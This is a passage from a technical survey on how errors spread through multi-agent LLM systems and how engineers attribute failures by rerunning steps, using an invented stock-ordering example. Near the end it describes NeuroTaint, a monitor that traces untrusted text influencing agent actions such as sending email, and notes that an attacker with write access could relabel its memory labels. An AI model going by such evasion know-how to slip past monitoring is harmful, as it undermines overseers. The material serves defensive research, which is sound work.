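In words, an output is correct only if its agent makes no mistake and accepts none from anyone else. Statisticians call this form a *noisy-OR*. In *Before Agents Speak*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule before the agents have produced anything, using risks that a trained model infers from the task, the agents' roles and the layout of the team. If the layout contains loops, the method starts with each agent's own risk and applies the rule repeatedly.

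The usual measure for such methods is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Lin and colleagues report an average of 0.846. Liu and colleagues' method improved the AUROC by an average of 6.1% over using each agent's own uncertainty alone. However, it takes $\alpha_{pv}$ from the recipient's own report of how far it accepted the message, and models' reports of what influenced them are often wrong.

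The rule also assumes that errors from different sources are independent, which fails when the sources have a common origin. Suppose the retriever is wrong 30% of the time, while the other four agents accept everything they receive and make no mistakes. The writer is then wrong exactly when the retriever is, so the true risk is 30% at every step. The noisy-OR rule gives:

| Step | True risk | Noisy-OR risk |
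|---|---|---|
| 1, retriever | 30% | 30% |
| 2 and 3, analysts | 30% | 30% |
| 4, critic | 30% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% |
| 5, writer | 30% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.49 ≈ 66% |

The calculation counts one possible misreading several times because the misreading reaches the writer by several routes. The resulting scores may still rank outputs well enough to produce a good AUROC, but they aren't reliable as probabilities when messages share a source.

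A noisy-OR also can't represent a message that makes its recipient less likely to err. Raising the source's risk can never lower the recipient's, and the recipient's total risk can never fall below the risk it would have without the message. A critical recipient can still end up with a lower risk than its source. For example, if the source's risk is 60%, the recipient accepts only a fifth of the source's errors and the recipient's own risk is 5%, its total risk is about 16%.

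Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, remove this restriction with a method called IE-Prop. For each message, a trained network takes in the task, the message and the recipient's output, and produces two numbers. The number $\delta^{(0)}$ is the effect on the recipient's risk score if the sender was right, and $\delta^{(1)}$ is the effect if the sender was wrong. Either can be positive or negative. Because nobody knows whether the sender was right, the method weights the two by the sender's estimated risk:

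$$\hat r_v = \sigma\Big(b_v + \sum_p \big[(1-\hat r_p)\,\delta_{pv}^{(0)} + \hat r_p\,\delta_{pv}^{(1)}\big]\Big).$$

The score $b_v$ comes from the recipient's own uncertainty, and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a probability.

Take a recipient with $b_v = -1$, which alone would mean a risk of 27%. With invented values for the two effects, the formula gives:

| What the recipient does | $\delta^{(0)}$ | $\delta^{(1)}$ | Risk if the sender's risk is 20% | Risk if the sender's risk is 80% |
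|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the message | −1.5 | 2 | 14% | 57% |
| Contradicts the message | 1.5 | −1 | 50% | 18% |

If the recipient contradicts the message, its answer is more likely to be correct when the sender is less reliable. The same formula applies whether the recipient corrects a false message or introduces an error into a true one, as when an agent turned a correct list of presidents' birthplaces into an incorrect one.

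Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents that answered mathematical, medical and general questions. On the mathematical and medical questions, its AUROC for the final answer was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a method that read the recipient's output but not the messages it had received. The advantage was about 0.06 in teams where one agent summarised the independent answers of the others, so the risk had only one step to travel, but only about 0.02 in sequential teams. In sequential teams, carrying the risk along the whole chain instead of using only the immediate sender's own uncertainty raised the average AUROC over all three kinds of question from 0.631 to 0.655. That gain was about as large as IE-Prop's whole advantage in those teams.

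IE-Prop could also detect errors by recipients when the sender was right. In medical cases of this kind, it separated wrong recipients from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.88, depending on model size. A noisy-OR would attribute such an error to the recipient's own risk, without using the evidence in the exchange.

These gains are modest and not universal. With the smallest model, IE-Prop was close to guessing on medical questions, at 0.49 to 0.53. With the largest, Liu and colleagues' rule did better in some sequential teams, for instance scoring 0.756 against 0.716 on mathematical questions when both methods used the probabilities of the model's words. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. IE-Prop also needs training runs with known correct answers and can score a message only after the recipient has responded. Its two effects are learned associations, so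 a high $\delta^{(1)}$ doesn't prove that the message caused the recipient's error.

### Chains in which the error score falls

The made-up gains in the stock example make the error grow, but real teams can shrink it. *Hallucination Cascade* reports 250 runs of three-agent chains, in which each agent received the question and all earlier answers and wrote its own version. A program and a judge model scored every factual claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), and an answer's score was the average over its claims. The score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, which means it was multiplied by 0.644. In two-agent chains, the factor was 0.837.

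Factual accuracy did not improve along with it. In the three-agent chains, it fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Tracking the claims from one agent to the next helps to explain how both can happen:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| A false claim survived | 21.3% |
| A false claim became weaker | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
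| A false claim became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Deleting claims can lower the score without making the answer more informative. If an answer contains six true claims and four false ones, and the next agent deletes three of the false claims and one of the true ones, the share of false claims falls from 40% to 17%, but the answer also loses a fact. The overall factor of 0.644 is an average, so it also hides the 7.3% of claims that got worse and can't show whether a particular error is among them.

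Differences between the models also distort the factor. The first agents in all chains had an average score of 0.418, and the last agents in the three-agent chains averaged 0.272. These match the averages for GPT-5.3 and LLaMA-3-70B, respectively, to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 evidently always came first and LLaMA-3-70B always came last. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 therefore partly reflects a change of model.

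A separate test that varied the order of the models allows a rough correction. GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 in first place and 0.326 or 0.338 in last place, depending on the order of the two models before it. Its last-place score was therefore about 0.8 times its first-place score. Passing an answer along the chain does seem to reduce hallucination, but by about a fifth rather than more than a third.

In Jamshidi's experiments, by contrast, errors grew. Six agents answered questions over five rounds, and each read its neighbours' previous answers before answering again. Without added protection, the amplification factor was 1.34, and it was 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections.

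The number of paths is one likely reason for the difference. A three-agent chain in which each agent sees all earlier answers has only two paths from the first agent to the last. If six agents all read one another's latest answers, an answer from the first round has 104 paths to any other agent's answer in the fifth. In the linear calculation, every link would need a gain below about 0.31 to keep the total below 1. A claim can also return to the agent that first made it, now apparently confirmed by others. It keeps spreading only while agents adopt it faster than they drop it. But the two experiments also used different questions and scores, so the layout may not account for the whole difference.

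### Comparing ways to organise a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest amplification factors. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and programming. In *independent* teams, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In *centralised* teams, one agent assigns and checks the others' work. In *decentralised* teams, all agents discuss the task. *Hybrid* teams combine a central agent with some direct discussion between agents.

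Kim and colleagues report an amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. It would be natural to read this as 17 times as many errors, but the factor measures something else. They define it as the extra computational work that comes from failures of coordination, and estimate it from the tokens in the traces. Their success rates give a very different picture:

| Layout | Success rate | Failure rate divided by a single agent's | Reported amplification factor |
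|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The third column is calculated from the second. For instance, independent teams fail 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than their average success rates imply. Either way, the differences are small, and decentralised teams failed slightly less often than a single agent even though their factor was 7.8.

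A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible here in any case. A single agent already fails 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would reach only 1.87. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If $n$ agents make errors independently with probability $p$, and one surviving error is enough to spoil the result, the team's failure rate is

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np,$$

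so it can be at most $n$ times a single agent's. Four agents that each err 10% of the time produce at least one error in about 34% of runs, or 3.4 times as often. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four agents.

The factor of 17.2 also can't be a gain along message paths, because agents in the independent teams sent one another no messages. An error could only go straight into the joined output. Kim and colleagues also found that the factor had no significant effect on success once they controlled for other features of the teams ($p = 0.66$). This is weak evidence either way, because they used only five values, one for each layout, across all six sets of tasks, and these can't separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the layouts.

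Their count of factual errors is a better guide to how checking affects errors. The three layouts in which agents check one another's work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams had 4.6% more. This fits the results from the chains, where later agents corrected many claims. It doesn't conflict with a gain above 1 in the stock example, because the effect of checking depends on whether the agent at a junction has anything to check against. The critic in that example receives only two analyses built on the same number. Suppose it also receives the warehouse report and catches enough mistakes to halve the gains of the links into it, from 0.7 to 0.35. The two paths through the critic then contribute 0.536 instead of 1.071. The total gain falls from 1.391 to 0.86, so the team now shrinks the error even though the arrows between the agents haven't changed.

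The effect of checking also depends on the kind of error. Single agents left out necessary context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and centralised teams reduced this to 8.3%. Centralised teams reduced accumulated numerical mistakes less, from between 20.9% and 24.1% to 18.3%. In hybrid teams, these mistakes rose to 26.4% because rounding errors spread from agent to agent. If an engineer measures a team's gain by planting one kind of error, other kinds may therefore not grow or shrink by the same factor.

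## Testing a suspected origin or path by rerunning the system

In the stock example, three routes lead from the retriever's misreading to the writer's advice not to order. But suppose the writer was also instructed to avoid tying up money in stock, and would have advised waiting even with the correct figure. The messages would look the same, but the misreading would not have caused the failure. A path in the graph therefore only suggests a possible cause. To test it, an engineer has to change something on the path, run the system again and see whether the result changes.

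### Three tests

| Test | Change in the stock example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Replace the retriever's 12,400 with 1,240 and rerun steps 2 to 5 | Would correcting this output have prevented the failure? |
| Blocking | Remove the first analyst's message from the writer's input, keep the critic's, and rerun step 5 | Did the advice depend on this message, given what else the writer received? |
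| Replacement for one recipient | Show 1,240 to the second analyst but 12,400 to the first, and rerun steps 3 to 5 | How much did it matter that the error reached this recipient? |

Correcting the retriever fixes the run. The first analyst now forecasts 3.1 weeks of stock, the second finds that only 40 units would be left when an order arrived, and the writer advises ordering. This supports the hypothesis that the misreading caused the failure, but correcting a carrier, which only passed the error on, can also fix the run. If the engineer instead changes the first analyst's 31 weeks to 3.1, the critic receives two conflicting analyses and the writer may well check the figures. A successful correction shows that changing that step was enough to fix the run. To show that the error began there, the engineer still has to compare the step's input with its output.

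Blocking the first analyst's message changes nothing, because the writer still has the critic's report. Correcting the figure for only the second analyst is more informative, because the critic then receives a forecast of 31 weeks from one analyst and a warning of 40 remaining units from the other. If the writer then checks the figures, we can infer that the false reassurance depended on both analysts receiving the same wrong number. Correcting the retriever's output for everyone can't show this, because it repairs both routes at once.

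Replacing a message for one recipient requires software between the sender and the recipient. *AgentCheck* (2026) intercepts every tool result and can change it before the agent reads it. As in a removal test, the sender's name should stay the same. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which models received identical wrong claims, labelled either as their own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

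### How many reruns a test needs

A failed run may succeed on a second attempt by chance, so an engineer needs two groups of reruns, called *arms*, from the same point, one with the correction and one without.

Suppose 20% of the unchanged reruns succeed and 70% of the corrected ones do. With $n$ reruns in each arm, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{n} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}.$$

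Ten reruns per arm give an interval of roughly 12 to 88 percentage points for the correction's effect, and a hundred narrow it to roughly 38 to 62. Ten are enough to suggest that the correction helps, but not to tell whether it matters a little or accounts for nearly the whole failure. Testing the retriever's output means rerunning four steps each time, so two arms of a hundred reruns take 800 model calls, compared with five for the original run.

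Testing many steps also raises the chance of blaming the wrong one. Suppose an engineer corrects one step after another, reruns the system once for each and stops at the first success. If 20% of reruns succeed even when the corrected step was harmless, the chance of at least one false success among five harmless steps is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. Requiring two successes in three reruns reduces the chance of a false success from 20% to about 10% for each step, but the chance of at least one among five harmless steps is still about 42%.

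### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

Writing a correction requires knowing what the agent should have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this requirement by having the same agent redo the step with the same input. It keeps everything before the step, lets the run continue from the new output, and repeats this to estimate how often the run fails.

Rerunning a step also reruns everything after it, which can make an early step appear to have caused an error that arose later. Suppose a planner acts before the retriever, and the retriever reads the report correctly in 80% of new attempts. Rerunning the planner's step lowers the failure rate to 20%, just as rerunning the retriever's does, because the retriever runs again in both cases. Shah therefore selects the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which rerunning still has a clear effect.

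That step can differ from the origin. Suppose that the critic opens the warehouse report in 30% of attempts and always saves the run when it does:

| Step redrawn | Failure rate if the critic never checks | Failure rate if the critic checks 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20% | 14% |
| Retriever | 20% | 14% |
| Either analyst | 100% | 70% |
| Critic | 100% | 70% |
| Writer | 100% | 100% |

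The rule correctly selects the retriever if the critic never checks, but it selects the critic if the critic sometimes checks, even though the misreading began with the retriever. The point of commitment is the last chance to rescue the run, while the decisive error is the earliest. With only a few reruns, the critic's effect may not appear, which would move the point of commitment to an earlier step.

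Shah tested the method only on small artificial systems whose causes were known in advance. The method found the right step in a three-step example, which confirms that the calculation works but doesn't show how well it works on real agents.

### Methods that rerun the system

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels failures automatically by correcting steps and rerunning the system. A model called the analyser receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting with the first step, it proposes a small correction to one step at a time, the system reruns the later steps, and a program checks the result. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error. The method also corrupts a randomly chosen step in successful runs and keeps the run as a labelled failure if the result is now wrong. Zhang and colleagues used these two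 procedures to produce more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems, then trained a small model on them to locate errors.

The published algorithm reruns each correction once and stops at the first success, so a lucky rerun can make it label a step before the real error. The analyser's access to the answer can cause the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues instruct the analyser not to reveal the full solution, but even a hint can make a run succeed. If its correction to the planner's message includes the report's figure of 1,240 units, the run succeeds and the planner is blamed for another agent's misreading.

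*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first divides each run into separate attempts at the task, because many runs contain several, each with a new plan. For each attempt, a model names a suspected faulty step and edits the coordinating agent's plan or one of its instructions. The system then restores a saved state and continues with the edited text. A model compares the new run with the original to judge whether the agents followed the edit and how much closer they came to solving the task. *DoVer* repeats each test three times.

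A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer than two succeed and at least two follow the edit without making much progress. If they do make progress, it is partially validated. Most other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit. The results for three sets of web and research tasks were:

| Tasks | Tests | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
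|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks used in Who&When | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA tasks used in Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA tasks, all at the easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

The reruns succeeded 18% of the time in the first two sets and 28% in the third. On mathematical problems, with a different agent system, 49% succeeded. Some of these successes may be luck, because Ma and colleagues compared the reruns with the original failures, not with unchanged reruns from the same saved state. They also tested two methods that use general criticism of the finished run to try to improve its answer, but neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. This comparison doesn't show how often an unchanged rerun from the point of the edit would succeed by chance, because both methods started after the run had gone wrong.

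In a run on a question about a train timetable, the model attributed the failure to a browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. When rerun with an instruction to open the file, the agent did so, but the run failed again, which refuted the hypothesis. Another case was inconclusive because the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, and the agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues later added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which edits of this kind solved three previously inconclusive cases.

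A validated edit shows that a repair works, but it may not correct the original mistake. In the stock run, telling the writer to open the warehouse report would work as well as correcting the retriever. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each rescue the same run, which is why they measure repairs instead of agreement with one marked step. A refuted hypothesis can also be partly right. In the modified example with two errors, correcting the retriever doesn't save the run, even though the retriever did misread the report.

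*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the rerun to revise the diagnosis. It proposes a faulty step, writes a patch for it and replays the run. If the outcome changes, it compares the failed and successful versions before making its final choice of faulty step. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to investigate.

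Pakhomov and Nijkamp's *REFLECT* inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation. It has two useful controls, an inert message and a repair at the wrong step. If either rescues the run as often as the proposed repair, the test gives little support to the diagnosis. But the main test ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and the controls ran at 0.2, so a difference between their results could come partly from the temperature.

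### Methods that predict the result of a rerun

Many methods are described as interventions but don't rerun the system. Instead, a model reads the log and predicts whether the run would have succeeded with a given correction. The prediction may be right, but it hasn't been tested, and it can contain the same errors that led to the diagnosis. A model that attributes the writer's advice to the first analyst will probably also predict that correcting the analyst would have changed that advice.

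Jiang and colleagues call their version a *static intervention*. Their method, SIRCA, starts from a user's complaint, or from the known task failure if there is none, and builds a graph of steps that may have led to it. A model receives up to five suspects and proposes up to four repairs, each affecting one or more steps. It also estimates whether each repair would be sufficient and how little it would change. A program then tries every combination of one to three proposals, at most 14 in all. For each, it deletes the affected steps from the graph and calculates

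$$0.50B + 0.35S + 0.15M - 0.03(k-1),$$

where $B$ is the share of path strength that the deletion removes, $S$ is the estimated sufficiency, $M$ is the estimated minimality and $k$ is the number of proposals. A combination is acceptable if $B$ is at least 0.8 and $S$ at least 0.65. The final choice also takes into account how strongly the earlier analysis held each step responsible.

This takes much less computation than replay and can identify several faults at once, such as the misread figure and the wrong delivery time. But deleting steps from a graph can't reveal that one of its arrows is false. Path strength doesn't identify the origin either, because deleting the writer cuts every route from the retriever to the user, just as deleting the retriever does. The method has to rely on the model's judgements to tell the two apart. In tests on telecommunications agents, where a run could have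 several marked causes, only about a fifth of the steps SIRCA identified were marked causes.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to a step that would repair a failed run. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it reruns the later steps where the software allows it and otherwise predicts the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that TraceElephant, a benchmark with replayable runs, changes the input to a suspected step and then runs only three more steps. Such a short replay can confirm that an agent reacts to a change, but the failure may lie further downstream. Reports should label these kinds of results differently, because a predicted success is weaker evidence than an observed one.

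### Starting from the same state

A rerun is a fair test only if it starts from the same state the original run was in at that point. Messages are only part of that state. Agents also change files, databases and web pages, and the surrounding software may hold unlogged values.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a restored system repeats its original run. They used a fixed program instead of a language model to exclude the model's own randomness. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state, let the program continue and compared the result with the original run. The saved and restored data were identical, but the continuation differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

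The saved state did not include the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed, so restored copies started from a different point in the random sequence. Five copies of the same state always matched, so comparing them with one another would not have exposed the fault. Saving the generator's position removed all the differences. The differences did not change the final result, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. Checking only whether the task succeeded would therefore also have missed the problem.

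Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and the answers differed in all four pairs they could compare. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls matched. An engineer who uses a hosted model can instead compare many unchanged reruns with many corrected ones, and check that the unchanged reruns behave like the original system.

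Correcting a message also leaves its earlier effects in place. Suppose the retriever has also written 12,400 to a shared file. Changing only its message tests what happens when the agents read the right number in one place and the wrong one in another. To test the effect of the whole mistake, the engineer has to correct the file too or restart from before the retriever wrote to it. Leftover changes can affect the results considerably. In a software repair benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt began with a correct code base, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

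### Redundant paths

A test that blocks one message at a time fails when paths are redundant, like the two that end at the writer. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* discusses a similar problem, in which two fires advance on a house. Fire A burns it down, but fire B would have done so soon afterwards. The usual test is whether the house would have survived without fire A. It would not have, so the test fails to identify fire A as the cause.

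Their solution is to ask the question under a suitable contingency, for example one in which fire B never started. This needs restrictions, because otherwise the same reasoning would make fire B a cause too. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler rule. A set of events caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The events and the outcome actually happened.
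2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts *as they actually were*.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In the stock example, neither message to the writer meets the second condition alone, even if the engineer keeps the other unchanged. Changing both messages prevents the advice, so together they are the cause and each is part of it. The retriever's misreading is a cause by itself, because correcting it changes both messages. When paths are redundant, an engineer who changes one link at a time can therefore miss that a link matters, but can still find an origin the paths share by correcting it.

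A different problem, which philosophers call *preemption*, arises when a backup takes over only after the original route fails. Suppose the writer consults the critic only if the first analyst doesn't answer. In the original run, the analyst answered, so the critic stayed silent. If the engineer blocks the analyst's message, the writer asks the critic, who gives the same wrong reassurance, and the analyst's message looks irrelevant. Halpern's rule suggests a better test, in which the engineer blocks the message and also keeps the critic silent, as in the original run. If the writer then no longer advises waiting, the analyst's message was a cause.

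The remedy for preemption costs one extra arm of reruns, once the engineer knows what the backup is. Comparing the new trace with the original helps to find it, because the critic's message appears only in the new one. When both messages arrived in the original run, the engineer needs four arms:

| Messages the writer receives | Advice if either message is enough | Advice if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
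| Both | Wait | Wait |
| First analyst's only | Wait | Order |
| Critic's only | Wait | Order |
| Neither | Order | Order |

The table assumes that the writer checks the warehouse report when it has no convincing reason to wait. With 100 reruns per arm, this takes 400 calls to the writer. Larger graphs have too many combinations to test, so it makes sense to first block all messages that descend from the suspected origin, and to test smaller groups only if that changes the result.

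Shah offers another approach, the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. In one artificial system, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and each did so in 30% of new attempts. Redrawing one step lowers the failure rate by 70 percentage points if the other mistake stays in place, but by only 21 points if the other step has already been redrawn. Each step's Shapley value is the average of these, 45.5 points. Shah's program estimated 44 for one step and 45 for the other.

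These scores divide the responsibility sensibly but don't show which repair would work. In the table above, each message gets half the responsibility in both columns. But blocking one message is enough if the error requires both, while the engineer must block both if either alone can cause it. The engineer should therefore keep the results of each arm as well as the scores.

All these results depend on which events the engineer includes, as Halpern and Pearl acknowledge for their own definition. If both analysts also read a shared file that is missing from the graph, blocking the retriever's messages can fail to prevent the error, and the graph won't show why. Halpern and Pearl's definition also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a recent extension to systems whose outcomes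 can vary. For agents, the practical equivalent is to test whether a change lowers the failure rate instead of whether it prevents the failure every time.

### The same mistake without transmission

Two agents can also make the same mistake without one having misled the other. Suppose one analyst tells a second that delivery takes one week, when it really takes three, and the second uses the one-week figure. Both may have read the same outdated instructions, and the second may have used the wrong figure even without the message. It would still seem obvious from the log that the error spread from the first analyst to the second, because the message came before the second analyst used the same figure.

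Sociologists have long faced this problem when studying, for example, why friends gain weight together. One friend may influence the other, similar people may become friends, or friends may share an environment. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observational data can't generally separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions or good measurements of the relevant traits. Finding that one person seems to follow another more than the reverse doesn't separate them either. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that researchers rarely know all the relevant traits, and that measuring them is expensive.

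Engineers have an advantage because they can rerun one agent without the other's message. With invented numbers, the test might give:

| What the second analyst receives | Error rate if the message misled it | Error rate if the cause is shared | Error rate if both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first analyst's message with "one week" | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same message without a delivery time | 5% | 80% | 50% |

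The difference between the rows measures how much the message contributed. The engineer needs to remove the wrong figure rather than correct it. If the first analyst's message were corrected to "three weeks", the second analyst might use that figure instead of relying on its outdated instructions. The error could then disappear even if the original message had no effect, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the first analyst had misled the second.

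Detecting a small contribution takes many reruns. If the second analyst errs 70% of the time with the wrong figure and 60% without it, the engineer needs about 170 reruns under each condition before the 95% confidence interval for a measured 10-point difference excludes zero.

To find the shared cause, the engineer can change the common instructions, the source or the model one at a time, with another set of reruns for each change. Correcting the instructions is straightforward, and a second source is useful if it doesn't draw on the first. The results of changing the model are harder to interpret, because a new model may behave differently in many other ways and still make the same mistake.

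*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Two closely related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models agreed on errors more often when they shared a developer or basic architecture, and when they were more accurate. Switching to better models may therefore make the agents' remaining mistakes more alike.

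Using different companies' models doesn't fully solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample was too small to establish that they shared wrong answers more often than by chance, but such cases show that agreement between different companies' models doesn't prove an answer correct.

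*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much stronger correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models share misconceptions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

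Shared settings can also make errors coincide. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern when the model answered each question independently, but did when all questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An engineer who reruns agents to learn whether an error spread between them or had a common cause should therefore use a new seed each time, because runs that share a seed may all repeat the same chance error.

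## Following a known false message forward

Reruns can confirm that the retriever's misreading caused the writer's bad advice, but other outputs may rest on the same wrong figure. Suppose the retriever also saved "12,400 units" to a shared file, and the next day another agent used that figure to plan extra storage space. A backward search from the writer's advice would not reach the storage plan, because the plan didn't contribute to the advice. To find the plan, the company has to search forward from the false message.

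### The forward search

1. Find the step that introduced the false statement, and every stored copy of it.
2. Follow the arrows forward and collect the *descendants*, meaning every output that a chain of arrows reaches.
3. Judge whether each descendant would still stand without the false statement.
4. Withdraw those that wouldn't, so that no agent can read them.
5. Recompute them from corrected inputs, in the order of the original run.
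6. List the descendants that have left the system, such as orders and emails.

In the stock example, the search reaches steps 2 to 5 and the storage plan, and all of them have to be redone. They all have to be withdrawn before any are recomputed. If the critic's report were recomputed while the old forecast was still available, the critic would read "31 weeks" again. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws all affected descendants of a faulty memory before rebuilding any. With complete records of what influenced what, this reduced exposure to invalid memories to zero, compared with 70% to 94% in systems that didn't follow the descendants.

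The idea is much older than language models. *DeepRewind* (2026), which applies it to the claims, plans and drafts of research agents, cites the truth-maintenance systems of the 1970s. These programs recorded the justification for each belief so that when an assumption failed, they could retract the beliefs that depended on it.

### Marking too much and marking too little

The simplest rule is to mark every output that was exposed to the false message, directly or through other agents. When agents share a full history, this marks every later output, including any that the message did not affect. Searching for copied text marks too few outputs in the stock run, where no later output repeats the figure 12,400.

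Security researchers face the same choice in *taint tracking*, which means following untrusted data through a program. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a taint tracker for language-model agents that also looks for similar meaning. It labels text from untrusted sources and stores the label with any memory made from that text. When an agent later takes a sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint compares the action's content with the labelled text. It looks for a planted marker, then shared wording, then similar meaning, first in the whole source and then in parts of it. If nothing matches, a model judges whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source.

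Cai and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. They compared it with FIDES, which treats a known path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of influence:

| How the source related to the action | Scenarios | Flagged by FIDES | Flagged by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its wording survived, at least in part | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Its content survived in other words or in fragments | 100 | 46 | 90 |
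| It influenced the choice of action but left no text | 40 | 17 | 37 |
| No influence, same topic | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| No influence, content available from the model's general knowledge | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| No influence, other cases | 180 | 94 | 1 |

Copied wording was enough to detect the influence in only 60 of the 200 scenarios with real influence. Overall, 92.1% of NeuroTaint's flags were correct, and it found 93.5% of the real cases. The corresponding figures for FIDES were 50.5% and 54.0%. The audit added a quarter of a second per run on average.

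NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios on the same topic, which is a bad sign for recalling false messages. Agents on one team usually discuss the same topic, so a correct stock report from another source could look like a descendant of the wrong one. The low number of other false alarms may also understate how many would occur in practice, because Cai and colleagues set the threshold for similar meaning at 0.95 for safe controls and 0.60 for ordinary comparisons, and in practice nobody knows in advance which runs are safe. The judgement about what the agent would have done is a model's untested prediction, so it could be wrong.

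The labels can also be wrong. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could relabel an entry.

### Following individual claims

One message can contain both true and false claims. Suppose the retriever's message gives the wrong stock figure and the correct delivery time of three weeks. If an agent uses only the delivery time, its output descends from the message but not from the false claim. Recording arrows between claims lets the company leave that output alone.

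An output that used the false claim may still be right. If the false count was 12,400 units and the true count is 1,240, the conclusion "We have more than 1,000 units" is still true. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how common this is using a simulated supply-chain assistant that stored conclusions drawn from 24 facts, six of them initially wrong. When the facts were corrected, only about a quarter of the conclusions drawn from them were wrong.

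The explanation relies on a *certificate*, a set of inputs that is enough to force a conclusion whatever the other inputs are. Suppose an agent warns of a late delivery when at least two of four danger signs are present, and three are present. Correcting any one sign leaves the warning valid, so a test that changes one sign at a time records no arrows. Correcting a second sign makes the warning wrong, but the record doesn't show this. A certificate avoids the problem by listing any two of the signs that are present. The warning stands as long as both do. If either changes, the system recomputes the warning from all four signs and records a new certificate, so it still needs the full list of inputs even though it follows only some of the arrows.

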